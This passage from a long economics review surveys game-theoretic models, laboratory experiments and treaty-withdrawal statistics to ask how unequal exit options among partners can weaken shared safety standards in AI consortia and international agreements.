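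In the bargaining models, by contrast, a better exit option never hurt the partner that had it. The results are compatible, since partners in those models divide a fixed benefit, while Bednar's model is about how large the benefit will be. A cloud company with a good alternative could get a larger share of a project that works less well.

Bednar gives every member the same exit value, but her equations also have a solution when the members differ. Suppose the contract fines each partner separately after a bad signal. The laboratory and the agency would stay and pay a fine of 2, but the cloud company would leave rather than pay more than 1. The laboratory and the agency then do all their work, and the cloud company neglects 60% of its own. Total neglect is 0.6, the same as if all three faced the lower fine, because the cloud company's neglect raises the signal to a level where any further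 neglect is too risky for partners facing the higher fine. One partner with a good exit option can therefore reduce overall compliance as much as three can, at least when the signal shows only total neglect.

Slippage in this model is constant, so a project with 10% slippage has a standard that is low in practice from the start. The standard erodes if a partner's exit option improves after signing. The written limit would still be 10 in 1,000, so comparing contracts would not reveal the change. Better monitoring could make up for the weaker punishment, though. By the formula, halving the noise reduces slippage as much as doubling *Q*, and inspectors don't need to threaten a partner who might leave.

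### A quarter of the harm, a quarter of the care

A partner may take care because it fears retaliation or because it may have to pay for part of the harm. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) is the standard model of how dividing the consequences weakens the second incentive. Border (2004), in notes with the same title, describes the setting as a team whose members can observe its total output but not one another's effort.

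Suppose a hospital group joins the medical project, and the four partners agree to split the cost of any harm equally. A partner that takes care *a* prevents *a* units of expected harm, at a cost of *a*²/2. If it bore all the harm, it would maximise *a* − *a*²/2 and choose *a* = 1. Because it bears only a quarter, it maximises *a*/4 − *a*²/2 and chooses *a* = 1/4. After the cost of care, the four partners together gain 0.875, compared with 2 if each had chosen *a* = 1.

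The exact fraction depends on the cost curve. If care cost *a*³/3, a partner bearing a quarter of the harm would take half the care. But a partner bearing only part of the harm takes too little care under any smooth cost curve that rises ever faster.

The partners would take full care again if each had to pay for all the harm. For harm worth 1, the four partners would pay 4 in total, but compensating the victims takes only 1. The other 3 has to go outside the group, because a partner that got money back would no longer be paying for all the harm. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) describes Holmström's remedy as an external "budget breaker" who uses group rewards and punishments. In an AI project, that could be a regulator that fines every partner for the whole harm, regardless of fault.

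The remedy is simple only if members can hide nothing but their effort. The same paper gives the example of professional cyclists, who also know more than their team managers about their own fitness on the day. A laboratory likewise knows more about its model than its partners do.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that a contract of this kind produces full effort from members who are indifferent to risk, but not generally from those who dislike it. For risk-averse teams he proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all the members but one after a bad result. This contract needs no outsider because the money stays in the team, but a partner such as a health ministry seems unlikely to sign it.

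Partners can't leave in Holmström's model. If they could, a fine for the whole harm would have the same weakness as Bednar's retaliation, because a partner might leave before paying. The model also suggests that care can decline without any threat. With the quadratic cost, if the project adds partners after the signing and divides the harm equally again, each partner's care falls from a third to a quarter and then to a fifth. In Bednar's model, new members don't change total neglect, because they too suffer the full punishment.

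### Why good compliance can hide a weak requirement

Partners that expect a requirement to be hard to enforce can write an easier one. By the mid-1990s, several scholars had argued that states mostly comply with international rules despite little enforcement, and that the remaining failures call for better management instead of penalties. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high, but argue that the treaties are often easy to comply with.

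A small example shows how this could conceal the effect of an exit option. Suppose a partner saves *d*² by cheating on a requirement of depth *d*, and its partners can impose a loss of at most 9 in response. They can enforce any depth up to 3. If a good exit option reduces the maximum loss to 4, they can enforce a depth of only 2. Partners that foresee this will write 2 into the contract and comply perfectly, as they would have done with 3. The compliance record is therefore the same, even though the exit option has reduced the required depth by a third.

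Richardson and Stähler (2018), in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, work out how much depth two countries would give up for this reason. The countries agree on a number λ between 0 and 1, the weight each must give to the other's welfare when setting its own policy. They choose λ before they know how much each will care about the policy, and they can't renegotiate. When they find out, each can stay or leave.

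The countries never choose full cooperation (λ = 1) if it carries a real risk of exit, because near that level a little more cooperation adds almost nothing to their joint welfare but still makes exit more likely. They also never make the agreement so shallow that exit becomes impossible, because slightly deeper cooperation would then clearly raise their joint welfare, and the small exit risk it introduces barely reduces it. A well-designed agreement can therefore still break up.

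Their worked example allows for unequal dependence. With λ at 0.5 and both countries equally sensitive to each other's policies, a country leaves when its own stake in the policy falls below half of its partner's. If one country is instead 1.9 times as sensitive to its partner's policies as its partner is to that country's, the more exposed country stays until its stake falls to about 26% of its partner's, but the less exposed one leaves once its stake is below 95%. In Richardson and Stähler's simulations, too, the less exposed country is always more likely to leave. They suggest that Brexit fits their model partly because Britain was the smaller and more sensitive side, but in their simulations that side is less likely to leave.

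This model produces shallow agreements and sudden exits but no gradual loosening, because the countries cannot revise λ. If they could, the less exposed country might ask for a lower λ instead of leaving.

### When a short agreement is a useful threat

In the models so far, easy exit has mostly been bad for the shared requirement. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) gives a reason why the prospect of a short agreement can make more countries join a long one. In its model, countries pollute, invest in green technology, and choose whether to join a treaty and how long it will last.

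If the treaty can fix both pollution and investment, members don't face hold-up, but most countries stay out and benefit from the others' efforts for free. If the treaty cannot fix investment, members face hold-up at every negotiation, because a country that has already invested in clean technology can expect demands for deeper cuts. A long treaty can postpone this problem, but only large coalitions commit to one.

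A country deciding whether to join therefore has to consider how its absence would change the treaty. Suppose it gets 10 as a member of a long treaty. If the others would sign the same long treaty without it, it would get 12 by staying out, so it stays out. If its absence would make them sign a short treaty and invest less, it might get only 9 by staying out, so it joins. According to the version published in 2016, such a treaty can under certain conditions achieve the best possible outcome for the countries as a whole, even though it doesn't cover investment.

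This suggests that being able to cancel an agreement does not always weaken cooperation. But in the good case the countries sign a long treaty, and the short treaty matters because they want to avoid it, so the result does not support giving a medical AI project a 90-day notice period. The result also depends on hold-up being a serious danger. Where countries can quickly install a cheap technology, they have little reason to fear a short treaty, and the incentive to join disappears.

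### Two AI developers that can race or slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking AI firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. They wrote the paper after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *a* with its own capability and shrink at rate *b* with its rival's, where *a* is larger than *b*. "Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means staying level with safety research. If one firm is ahead of the other, pacing normally requires it to let the other catch up.

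The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*. This is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing as attractive as it is under the actual risk, which may rise. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither firm can do better by changing only its own.

| Effective hazard | Outcome | If *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not | Below 0.5 |
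| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard is below that cutoff, the extra growth is worth the risk for the firms, though it may not be for anyone else. The upper cutoff exceeds the lower one because a firm that slows down alone loses its own growth while its rival's continues.

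In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing from a level start, but they can still be stuck in a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leading firm keeps racing because it would earn less, though only by about 1.5%, if it slowed down until its rival caught up and then raced again. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 with *g* = 0.9.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If each firm sees what its rival has built only after a delay *L*, a firm can race in secret and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other responds. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with no delay, and above the upper cutoff it survives any delay. In the middle range, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With the rates in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.6 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the longest tolerable delay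 is 0.09 units of time. It rises to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. These rates are illustrative, so the units don't correspond to months or years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators placed inside the firms could shorten the delay.

Most of their results assume firms with identical profits and no option to leave except by racing. One result covers firms whose profits differ. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, lasting joint pacing from a level start is possible only if each firm prefers it to both racing. Suppose the hazard is 0.6 and a racing rival hurts the second firm less, so that its *b* is 0.4. The first firm prefers pacing once the hazard is above 0.5, but the second prefers it only above 0.8, so the arrangement fails. The partner that the other can hurt less breaks the arrangement, as with Richardson and Stähler's two countries.

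### Joining or defecting from an agreement on AI chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a treaty between two powers that build AI. The proposed hardware, a secure processor on each AI chip, could give the other side proof of how the chip had been used, or block forbidden computations.

Cooperation is worth 1 to each side. If one side defects, the other does too, and a race follows. Winning is worth *v*, while losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and otherwise the side that defected first wins with probability *q*. The treaty is stable if

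*v*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that *v* might be at most 1.5 and *p* at least 10%. At those values, defection pays only if the first to defect has more than a 74% chance of winning. If *v* is 2 and *p* is still 10%, the threshold falls to 56%. If *p* is at least 1 − 1/*v*, which is a third when *v* is 1.5, the treaty is stable even when the defector is sure to win. (Aarne and Petrie give this value as 1/*v*, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/*v*.) Their weakest assumption is probably that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, and they acknowledge that a more realistic value for losing could make defection more tempting.

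Unequal exit matters when the two sides decide whether to join. A leading developer with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race, so it would refuse a treaty worth 1 to each side. The other side would expect only 0.27 from the race, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could make concessions to the leader. If it can transfer value one for one, any concession between 0.08 and 0.73 leaves both better off than racing. Concessions of money or access to chips would not change the safety rules. An exemption from the rules would weaken the treaty's safety standard from the start and bring back some of the risk that the treaty was meant to remove.

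The model doesn't cover a lead that grows after signing, but the same calculation applies. With a 70% chance of winning, the leader expects a payoff of 0.945 from a race, so it can't believably threaten to leave. At 80% it can, and under the outside-option principle it can then ask for a concession. If that concession is a looser safety rule, the shared standard erodes.

Aarne and Petrie also conclude from the model that a treaty relying only on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips, even though it is easier to leave. Under verification alone, either side can abandon the rules at once, but the other side quickly sees this and does the same, which keeps *q* close to 50%. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly found a way around the controls would have a large advantage over a rival whose chips were still restricted. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield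 had made a related point without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They listed limited gains from exploiting a partner's cooperation, and limited losses from being exploited, among five conditions that help AI companies cooperate.

How the chips receive new rules also affects whether the rules erode. If users can decline updates, they will accept only those that give them more freedom, so the rules can only loosen. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet and see a use for it where the first rules are very strict. In another design, the rules expire unless the members sign new ones, and the chips fall back on restrictive basic rules until they do. A failure to agree then leaves everybody with strict rules, which strengthens the bargaining position of the partner that wants them. This design also lets any member with a veto hold up the others for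 reasons unrelated to safety.

### Which models include unequal exit

| Model | Can a partner leave? | Do exit options differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Bednar | Yes, permanently | No |
| Holmström | No | No |
| Downs and colleagues | Their argument is about depth | No |
| Richardson and Stähler | Yes, once conditions are known | Yes, in one version |
| Battaglini and Harstad | Countries can stay out of a treaty | The result doesn't depend on it |
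| Fudenberg and Koh | Only by racing | One result allows unequal profits |
| Aarne and Petrie | Yes, by defecting | Only when the sides decide whether to join |

None of these models combines unequal exit options with a rule that the partners can revise during the project. In the models where exit options are unequal, the result is a shallow first agreement, a concession at the start or a break-up. The standard weakens gradually only under a further assumption, such as an exit option that improves after signing.

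In the bargaining models, a stronger bargaining position should lead to a looser written limit or a larger side payment. In the compliance models, weaker punishment can lead partners to do less of the work the limit requires while the limit itself stays the same, so a study that compares only successive versions of the agreement would miss the change.

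## Laboratory experiments on exit, group standards and shared blame

Most players in laboratory experiments on exit and group standards are students who don't know each other. They usually cannot change the rules of the game, so the experiments are better at showing whether people keep up a standard than whether they would agree to lower it.

### Bargaining with somewhere else to go

In a 1989 experiment, Binmore and colleagues compared the outside-option principle with the older practice of treating an outside option as a disagreement payoff, and the principle performed well.

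In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the outside option, the cost of delay, the chance that the game would end and who moved first, in every combination. The theoretical predictions mostly failed, and players often wasted money that a quicker or better deal would have saved. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. But behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a bigger difference.

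The theory therefore seems better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. A strict partner with nowhere else to go might hold out for more than the models in the earlier sections predict, which would slow the erosion of safety requirements but also cause some talks to fail. It might also behave differently from these players, who were only dividing money. A player who gave way lost a few dollars and put no one else at risk.

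### Leaving a partner who may be slacking

Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, studied whether people keep working on a joint project that they can leave. The 291 subjects, from the University of Pittsburgh, played in pairs. In each round, both players privately decided whether to work, which cost $1. The project earned $5 if it succeeded and $2 if it failed, and the players split this equally. It succeeded 98% of the time if both worked, 50% if one did and 10% if neither did. Players saw the result but not each other's choice, so a player who had worked on a failed project could not be sure whether to blame the partner or bad luck.

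On average, each player earned $1.47 a round if both worked and $1.15 if both slacked. If only one worked, the worker earned $0.75 and the slacker $1.75. After every round, the payments had a one-in-five chance of stopping. In most sessions, either player could also end the partnership. In the simplest version, both players then received the same fixed amount for every remaining round.

| What each player got per round after a break-up | Players who worked in round one | Share of rounds 2–5 with the partnership intact | Players who worked in round five |
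|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could leave | 48.5% | 100% | 36.1% |
| $0.75 | 62.8% | 97.0% | 51.2% |
| $0.85 | 63.0% | 98.0% | 48.7% |
| $0.95 | 82.8% | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| $1.05 | 63.2% | 74.9% | 37.1% |
| $1.15 | 51.2% | 79.2% | 37.3% |
| $1.25 | 60.2% | 75.8% | 36.8% |
| $1.35 | 53.3% | 74.1% | 31.1% |

The option to leave made players more cooperative from the start. Across the versions with equal exit payments, 62.6% worked in the first round, compared with 48.5% when nobody could leave. The gap was present at the beginning of the sessions, before anyone had seen a partner leave. Wilson and Wu suspect that the option prompted players to think about the partnership's future.

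Larger exit payments ended more partnerships but had no clear effect on how often players worked while their partnership lasted. After working and seeing a failure, experienced players left 4% of the time when leaving paid less than $1 and 27% of the time when it paid more. This is evidence that easy exit causes break-ups, but it gives little support to the idea that easy exit makes partners who stay together put in less effort.

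The change came at around $1, which is odd. Two players who both slack earn $1.15 on average, so in theory nobody should leave for $1.05. But a slacker is only certain of getting $1, and a cautious player may prefer a sure $1.05 to a gamble with a slightly higher average. Similarly, a real partner might leave a risky joint project for a safe alternative that is worth less on average. Its partners would then be wrong to dismiss its threat to leave.

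Moderately good exit options reduced joint earnings the most. Wilson and Wu scored these earnings from 0%, for two players who always slack, to 100%, for two who always work. Among experienced players, the score averaged about 47% when exit paid less than $1 and about 24% when it paid $1.05. It then rose by roughly 10 points for each further 10 cents, mainly because the people who left received more. At $1.05, experienced players earned significantly less than those who couldn't leave. This fits Bednar's result that an exit option worse than a working partnership can harm the people who hold it. However, only 16 people played the $1.05 version, and the difference is not significant when the analysis includes partnerships from early in the session.

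In *Better stuck together or free to go*, Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) varied the barriers to leaving a two-person project whose results depended partly on chance. Higher barriers raised earnings overall. When the barriers were low, too many players left, partly because they overestimated how likely their partner was to leave and did not want to end up alone in the project.

### Who gains from a break-up, and who takes the blame

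In the versions so far, both players got the same amount after a break-up. Wilson and Wu also tried three rules that paid one player more than the other. The table compares these rules with the equal payment of $1.25, using data from the last ten partnerships in each session.

| Rule after a break-up | Players who worked in round one | Share of rounds 2–5 with the partnership intact | Players who worked in round five |
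|---|---|---|---|
| Both get $1.25 | 57.1% | 69.8% | 31.4% |
| The player who leaves gets $1.25, the other $0.75 | 8.9% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| The player who leaves gets $1.25, the other $1.35 | 47.9% | 75.5% | 28.6% |
| The player who worked more often gets $1.25, the other $0.75 | 89.3% | 93.7% | 74.4% |

Under the rule that rewarded leaving, 89% of first-round choices were to leave immediately. When both players left at once, a coin toss decided who got the larger amount, so each could expect $1.00 on average. They would have earned more if both had stayed and slacked. But anyone who expected the other to leave was better off leaving too, and almost everyone came to expect it. Wilson and Wu compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, when many of its partners moved to rival firms. An AI consortium could face the same danger if the first member to leave can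 take the best engineers or the customers. Its safety requirements would then end with the consortium rather than weaken gradually while it lasted.

The rule that slightly favoured the player left behind gives better evidence about erosion. Leaving still paid $1.25, only 10 cents less than being left. Yet after working and seeing a failure, players left just 9% of the time, compared with 27% in the versions where exit paid both players the same amount above $1. More of them slacked instead, with the share doing so after a failure rising from 25% to 49%. Each player seems to have waited for the other to end the partnership.

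A consortium that charges members for leaving could get the same result. If the laboratory in the medical project suspected that the cloud company had stopped maintaining the filters, it might stay to avoid losing its deposit but spend less time on its own tests. The written limit would remain at 10 in 1,000 while both did less to meet it. The experiment supports this only in part, because overall cooperation under the rule was not significantly lower than under comparable equal payments.

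Under the last rule in the table, which deals with shared blame, a computer acting as a judge looked up every choice the two players had made and gave the larger payment to whoever had worked more often. Almost nine in ten players worked in the first round, and about three quarters were still working in the fifth. This was the only version in which people became more cooperative as they gained experience. They were also patient with each other. After working and seeing a failure, two thirds kept working, 22% left and 11% slacked.

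Both this rule and the rule that rewarded leaving paid a total of $2.00 a round after a break-up. Changing only who got the larger share raised first-round cooperation from 9% to 89%. When blame was assigned to individuals, a conscientious player could leave without losing much, and a careless player had reason to fear being left.

In Holmström's model, people take too little care because each bears only part of the consequences. The judge offers a way to restore some of that care without making everybody pay for all the harm. But the judge in this experiment had a complete and accurate record, charged nothing and could not be lobbied. Someone investigating a real AI failure might have to decide whether a rushed test, a missing filter or badly vetted data caused it, with each partner holding the records of its own part. Only 27 people played the version with the judge. Wilson and Wu also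 did not test the judge in a partnership that nobody could leave, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of assigning blame from the effect of the exit option that came with it. Failures harmed only the players, so the experiment does not show how much responsibility people feel for harm to outsiders when several of them contributed to it.

### The weakest-link game

In Wilson and Wu's game, a player could gain by slacking while the other worked, but standards can also fall when nobody gains from lowering them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with an imaginary flat island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its coast. The sea floods the whole island if it gets over any one dike, so the lowest dike determines everybody's protection. The medical AI service would be like this if a single missing filter let dangerous answers through, however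 good the release tests were.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, turned the idea into a standard experiment. Each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others will choose, and earns

20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort) + 60.

Each player earns 130 if everybody chooses 7 and 70 if everybody chooses 1. Someone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 earns only 10. Once everyone has chosen the same number, no player can gain by changing alone. Each step up costs that player 10 without raising the minimum, and each step down saves 10 but loses 20 because the minimum falls. All players want the whole group to choose 7, so there is no strict or lax partner. The danger is that someone picks a lower number out of caution or by mistake.

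*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) summarizes this early research, in which pairs often settled on the highest effort but groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the lowest. Later experimenters tried to help larger groups by letting them talk or giving them a leader, with mixed results. Starting with a small group and adding members slowly worked better. Groups of up to nine built this way usually stayed above the lowest effort, though they rarely reached the highest.

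Riedl and colleagues then let players choose their partners. Students at Maastricht University played 30 rounds in groups of eight, with the payoffs given above. In eight of the groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In another ten, players chose their effort and ticked the names of those they wanted to play with, and two players interacted only if each had ticked the other. A player's payoff then depended on the lowest effort among the people they interacted with and was proportional to the number of those people, so a player who interacted with six of the other seven received six sevenths of the usual payoff.

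Average effort started at similar levels, 5.66 without partner choice and 5.99 with it, but then fell in the groups without partner choice and rose in the others. Without partner choice, the share of players choosing 7 fell from 64% to about 30%, and from round 19 the most common choice was 1. Three of these eight groups, however, held the highest effort for a dozen rounds. With partner choice, nine of the ten groups reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. Over the whole game, effort averaged 4.00 without partner choice and 6.85 with it.

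The players achieved this by excluding people. They excluded a partner 38.5% of the time when that partner's effort was below their own and the lowest among their partners, but only 0.6% of the time when it was at least as high as their own. About 72% of the excluded lowest performers raised their effort in the following round, and most of them asked to be let back in. After round ten, almost no one was excluding anyone. The standard tightened in practice without a written requirement of 7, and the possibility of exclusion was enough to maintain it.

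The same thing happened in groups of 24. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that earnings were about 50% higher with partner choice and that results were similar under several rule changes. Partner choice helped even when exclusion cost the excluded player nothing, so lost income can't fully explain the effect.

The standard theory of such games did not predict this. Riedl and colleagues calculated that if players usually gave the best short-term response and sometimes made mistakes, groups would end up at the lowest effort, with or without partner choice. But the actual players were often willing to lose money for a while. In 52% of cases where players dropped someone, their own earnings fell in that round.

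This willingness matters most when a standard slips in small steps. Suppose everyone in a group of eight is at 7 and one member drops to 6. A player who excludes that member earns six sevenths of 130, or about 111, while a player who follows the member down to 6 earns 120. If the whole group settles at 6 and someone drops to 5, excluding that member earns 103 and following earns 110. At every level down to 2, following a one-step drop earns more in the short run than excluding the member who dropped. After a sudden drop from 7 to 1, however, following earns only 70, while excluding still earns 111. Partners who look only at the next quarter could therefore punish a large breach but follow a series of small ones to the lowest level.

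### When the careless partner is hard to replace

Exclusion works well in this game partly because every partner is equally valuable. Each player in a group of eight loses a seventh of the payoff by dropping someone. In the medical project, however, the cloud company supplies all the chips. If a partner at effort 1 provided half of the project's value, excluding it would leave the others with half of 130, or 65, which is less than the 70 they would earn by lowering their own effort to 1. With these payoffs, exclusion is not worthwhile in the short run if the careless partner provides more than about 46% of the value.

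Being able to end a relationship can therefore raise or lower a standard. In the experiment by Riedl and colleagues, conscientious players could drop a careless partner and lose little, and effort rose. A consortium would lack this protection if only the careless partner could leave without losing much.

Wilson and Wu did not test that arrangement, in which the same player always gets more from a break-up, whatever either of them has done. They note that it could be "abusive", because the player with the better exit option could slack while the other kept working. Suppose, using their payoffs, that the strong player would get $1.25 a round after a break-up and the weak player $0.75. The strong player announces that it will work only every other round and will leave if the weak player ever slacks. If the weak player gives in, the strong one averages $1.61 a round and the weak one $1.11, which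 is still more than the weak player would get from a break-up. Slacking in response wouldn't help the weak player. The threat to leave is credible because the strong player would get $1.25 a round from leaving and only $1.15 from mutual slacking.

People might refuse such an offer out of anger or pride, and in Kahn and Murnighan's experiment, players without an outside option demanded more than theory predicted. The weak player also can't tell whether the strong one is keeping to every other round, since both see only successes and failures. A direct test would give one member of each group a better exit payment halfway through the game, then let the group vote on lowering a minimum effort it had already agreed on. If unequal exit terms weaken shared standards, groups where a lax member gets the better payment should vote for a lower minimum than groups where a strict member gets it.

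## Statistical studies of withdrawal and of standards committees

The students in Wilson and Wu's experiment played for about a dollar a round. Governments that leave treaties and companies that leave standards committees have much more at stake, and researchers have collected data on hundreds of such cases. They have mostly counted exits, exit clauses and delays, and have seldom measured how strict a requirement was before and after a member left or threatened to leave. Researchers can therefore use these data to test parts of the exit explanation, but not whether unequal exit weakens shared rules.

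### How often states leave treaties

Helfer compiled a database of withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. He counted 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few agreements, since only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5%) had lost any member. Among treaties from the first five years after the war, the share was 14%.

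Many of these exits involve no dispute. When a state ratifies certain revised conventions of the International Labour Organization, it automatically leaves the older version. It then appears in the data as having withdrawn, even though the new convention may impose stricter requirements.

The database also leaves out successful threats to leave, because Helfer excludes cancelled notices of withdrawal. For example, the United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which limits what airlines owe injured passengers, because it wanted higher compensation. It got changes it could accept and cancelled the notice before it took effect. This is a serious gap for the study of erosion because, in the bargaining models, a partner with a good exit option usually gets a concession and stays. A count of departures therefore misses the cases where the option had the most influence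 on the rule.

### Leaving compared with breaking the rules

Helfer points out that because exit is lawful, the other members have few ways to respond to it. They cannot bring a case before the treaty's tribunal over what a state does after leaving, impose the treaty's penalties on that state, or suspend their own obligations in response. They can withhold the benefits of membership, but only those from which outsiders can be excluded.

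In return, the departing state loses its seat and its influence over later rules, both of which a state that breaks the treaty normally keeps. If the cloud company in the medical project secretly broke the limit of 10 in 1,000, it could still come to the next meeting and argue for 40. If it left, the laboratory and the agency would decide without it. The wording of a requirement may therefore be safer if a lax partner leaves permanently than if it stays, although the requirement then covers less of the activity it was meant to control.

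Leaving to return on easier terms is closer to erosion. Helfer cites Caribbean states that withdrew from a human rights treaty and then tried to ratify it again with a reservation about the death penalty. The treaty's text stayed the same, but these states wanted fewer obligations under it.

Exit can also make obligations more demanding. At the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gave developing countries special benefits. They then ratified the new World Trade Organization agreement as a single package. Developing countries had to accept a broad set of obligations that favoured American and European interests. Here and in the Warsaw case, the rule moved towards what the state with the better alternative wanted, as the bargaining models predict. But Helfer chose these examples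 to illustrate types of exit, so they don't show how often exit has this effect.

### What happens to an organisation after a member leaves

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 intergovernmental organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, closed its headquarters or held no full meeting for ten years, unless it merged or had a successor. By this definition, 136 died, about a quarter.

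They used a Cox model, which compares organisations of the same age, to estimate how much a withdrawal announced in the previous year raised or lowered an organisation's risk of death. The model controlled for each organisation's region, purpose and size, and for the world wars. Missing data reduced the sample to 485 organisations. The multiples below follow from the published coefficients and standard errors.

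| Event in the previous year | Risk of death compared with no such event | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any member announced its exit | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.3 times |
| Each additional member announcing its exit | 1.3 times | 0.7 to 2.5 times |
| A founding member announced its exit | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 20 times |
| An economically powerful member announced its exit | Practically zero | Not meaningful |

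Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawals do not generally cause organisations to end. The data are consistent with that conclusion but also with a large effect. Withdrawals occurred in only 1.4% of the yearly observations and organisations ended in only 0.7%, so the range for an ordinary exit is wide, from a 60% reduction in the risk of ending to a sixfold increase.

The result for founders is statistically clearer, but its cause is uncertain. Demand for tin fell in the early 1980s, and in 1982 the United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, declined to sign its new treaty. The council could not keep tin prices up and ended in 1990. The founders' exit may have hurt it, but the collapse of the tin market would have hurt it anyway. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge that a founder's departure is sometimes a symptom of an organization's decline.

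The estimate for powerful states is too extreme to read as an effect size. A Cox model typically produces an estimate like this when no organisation died in the year after an event. The raw counts are easier to interpret. Economically powerful members left 51 organisations, and five of these eventually died, a smaller share than in the whole sample. The United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. None of them died, and it later rejoined six.

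Across all states, 40% of those that left an organisation later rejoined it. Exits followed by a return were associated with a lower risk of the organisation dissolving, and permanent exits with a somewhat higher risk. Part of this difference arises simply because a state can only rejoin an organisation that still exists.

Survival is also a poor measure of strictness. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in the mid-1990s, the agency lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms. The study counts this as a survival, and it may well have been a success. But an AI inspectorate that lost a quarter of its budget and survived by doing fewer inspections would also count as a survival, even though its checking had weakened.

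The whaling commission is a more direct example of a requirement under pressure. Japan lobbied for years to lift the 1986 moratorium on commercial whaling, the other members refused, and Japan left in 2019. The remaining members were more united against whaling. The moratorium held both while Japan could leave and after it did, but it no longer covers Japan. This is the break-up outcome in Slapin's game, and a count of dead organisations would miss it because the commission survived.

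### Who gets an exit clause

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that weak states often want a right to leave more than strong states do. In their regression analysis of organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted voting than where they needed unanimity.

Their explanation is that members who expect to be outvoted want insurance. Suppose an organisation's original rules are worth 3 to its weaker members, and the stronger members can later propose changes that transfer *x* from the weaker members to themselves. Under unanimity, the weaker members block any such change and keep their 3. Under majority voting without a right to leave, *x* could be 5, which would leave the weaker members with −2. If the weaker members can leave freely, the stronger ones will stop at 3, because any larger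 change would drive the weaker members out.

An exit clause therefore protects a partner much less than a veto does, because it prevents a loss but doesn't preserve any of the original gain. It can still help a strict partner. If the two companies in the medical project could outvote the agency, a right to leave with its records would limit how far they could raise the number of dangerous answers. Daßler and colleagues give the example of the eastern European states that joined the European Union after it had given up most national vetoes. These states demanded an exit right as protection against later policy changes.

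Organisations with an exit clause tend to be the ones without a veto, which complicates any attempt to test whether exit clauses erode standards. A missing veto could itself make a requirement easier to loosen, so a researcher who compared organisations with and without exit clauses might blame the clause for the effect of the voting rule. An exit clause can also matter even if it is never used. In the model, the stronger members foresee the exit and hold back without anyone needing to make a threat.

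Helfer also argues that easy exit encourages more states to join a treaty and may let them accept deeper commitments, since they can leave if the treaty turns out badly. But it also invites opportunistic threats to leave, and members who fear that others will leave have less reason to put effort into compliance. If exit is too hard, states may refuse to join or may break the rules when compliance becomes burdensome.

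Forbidding exit doesn't always prevent it. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but Indonesia left in 1965. It soon returned, and both sides treated the episode as a temporary absence.

### Four months' notice or twelve

Most exit clauses require advance notice but no reasons. Arms-control treaties usually require a withdrawing state to cite extraordinary events but let it judge whether the events qualify. The proposals for AI treaties borrow from this tradition, with very different notice periods.

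| Agreement or proposal | Notice before leaving |
|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| New START, on nuclear arms | 3 months |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 4 months |
| START, on nuclear arms | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | 1 year |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |

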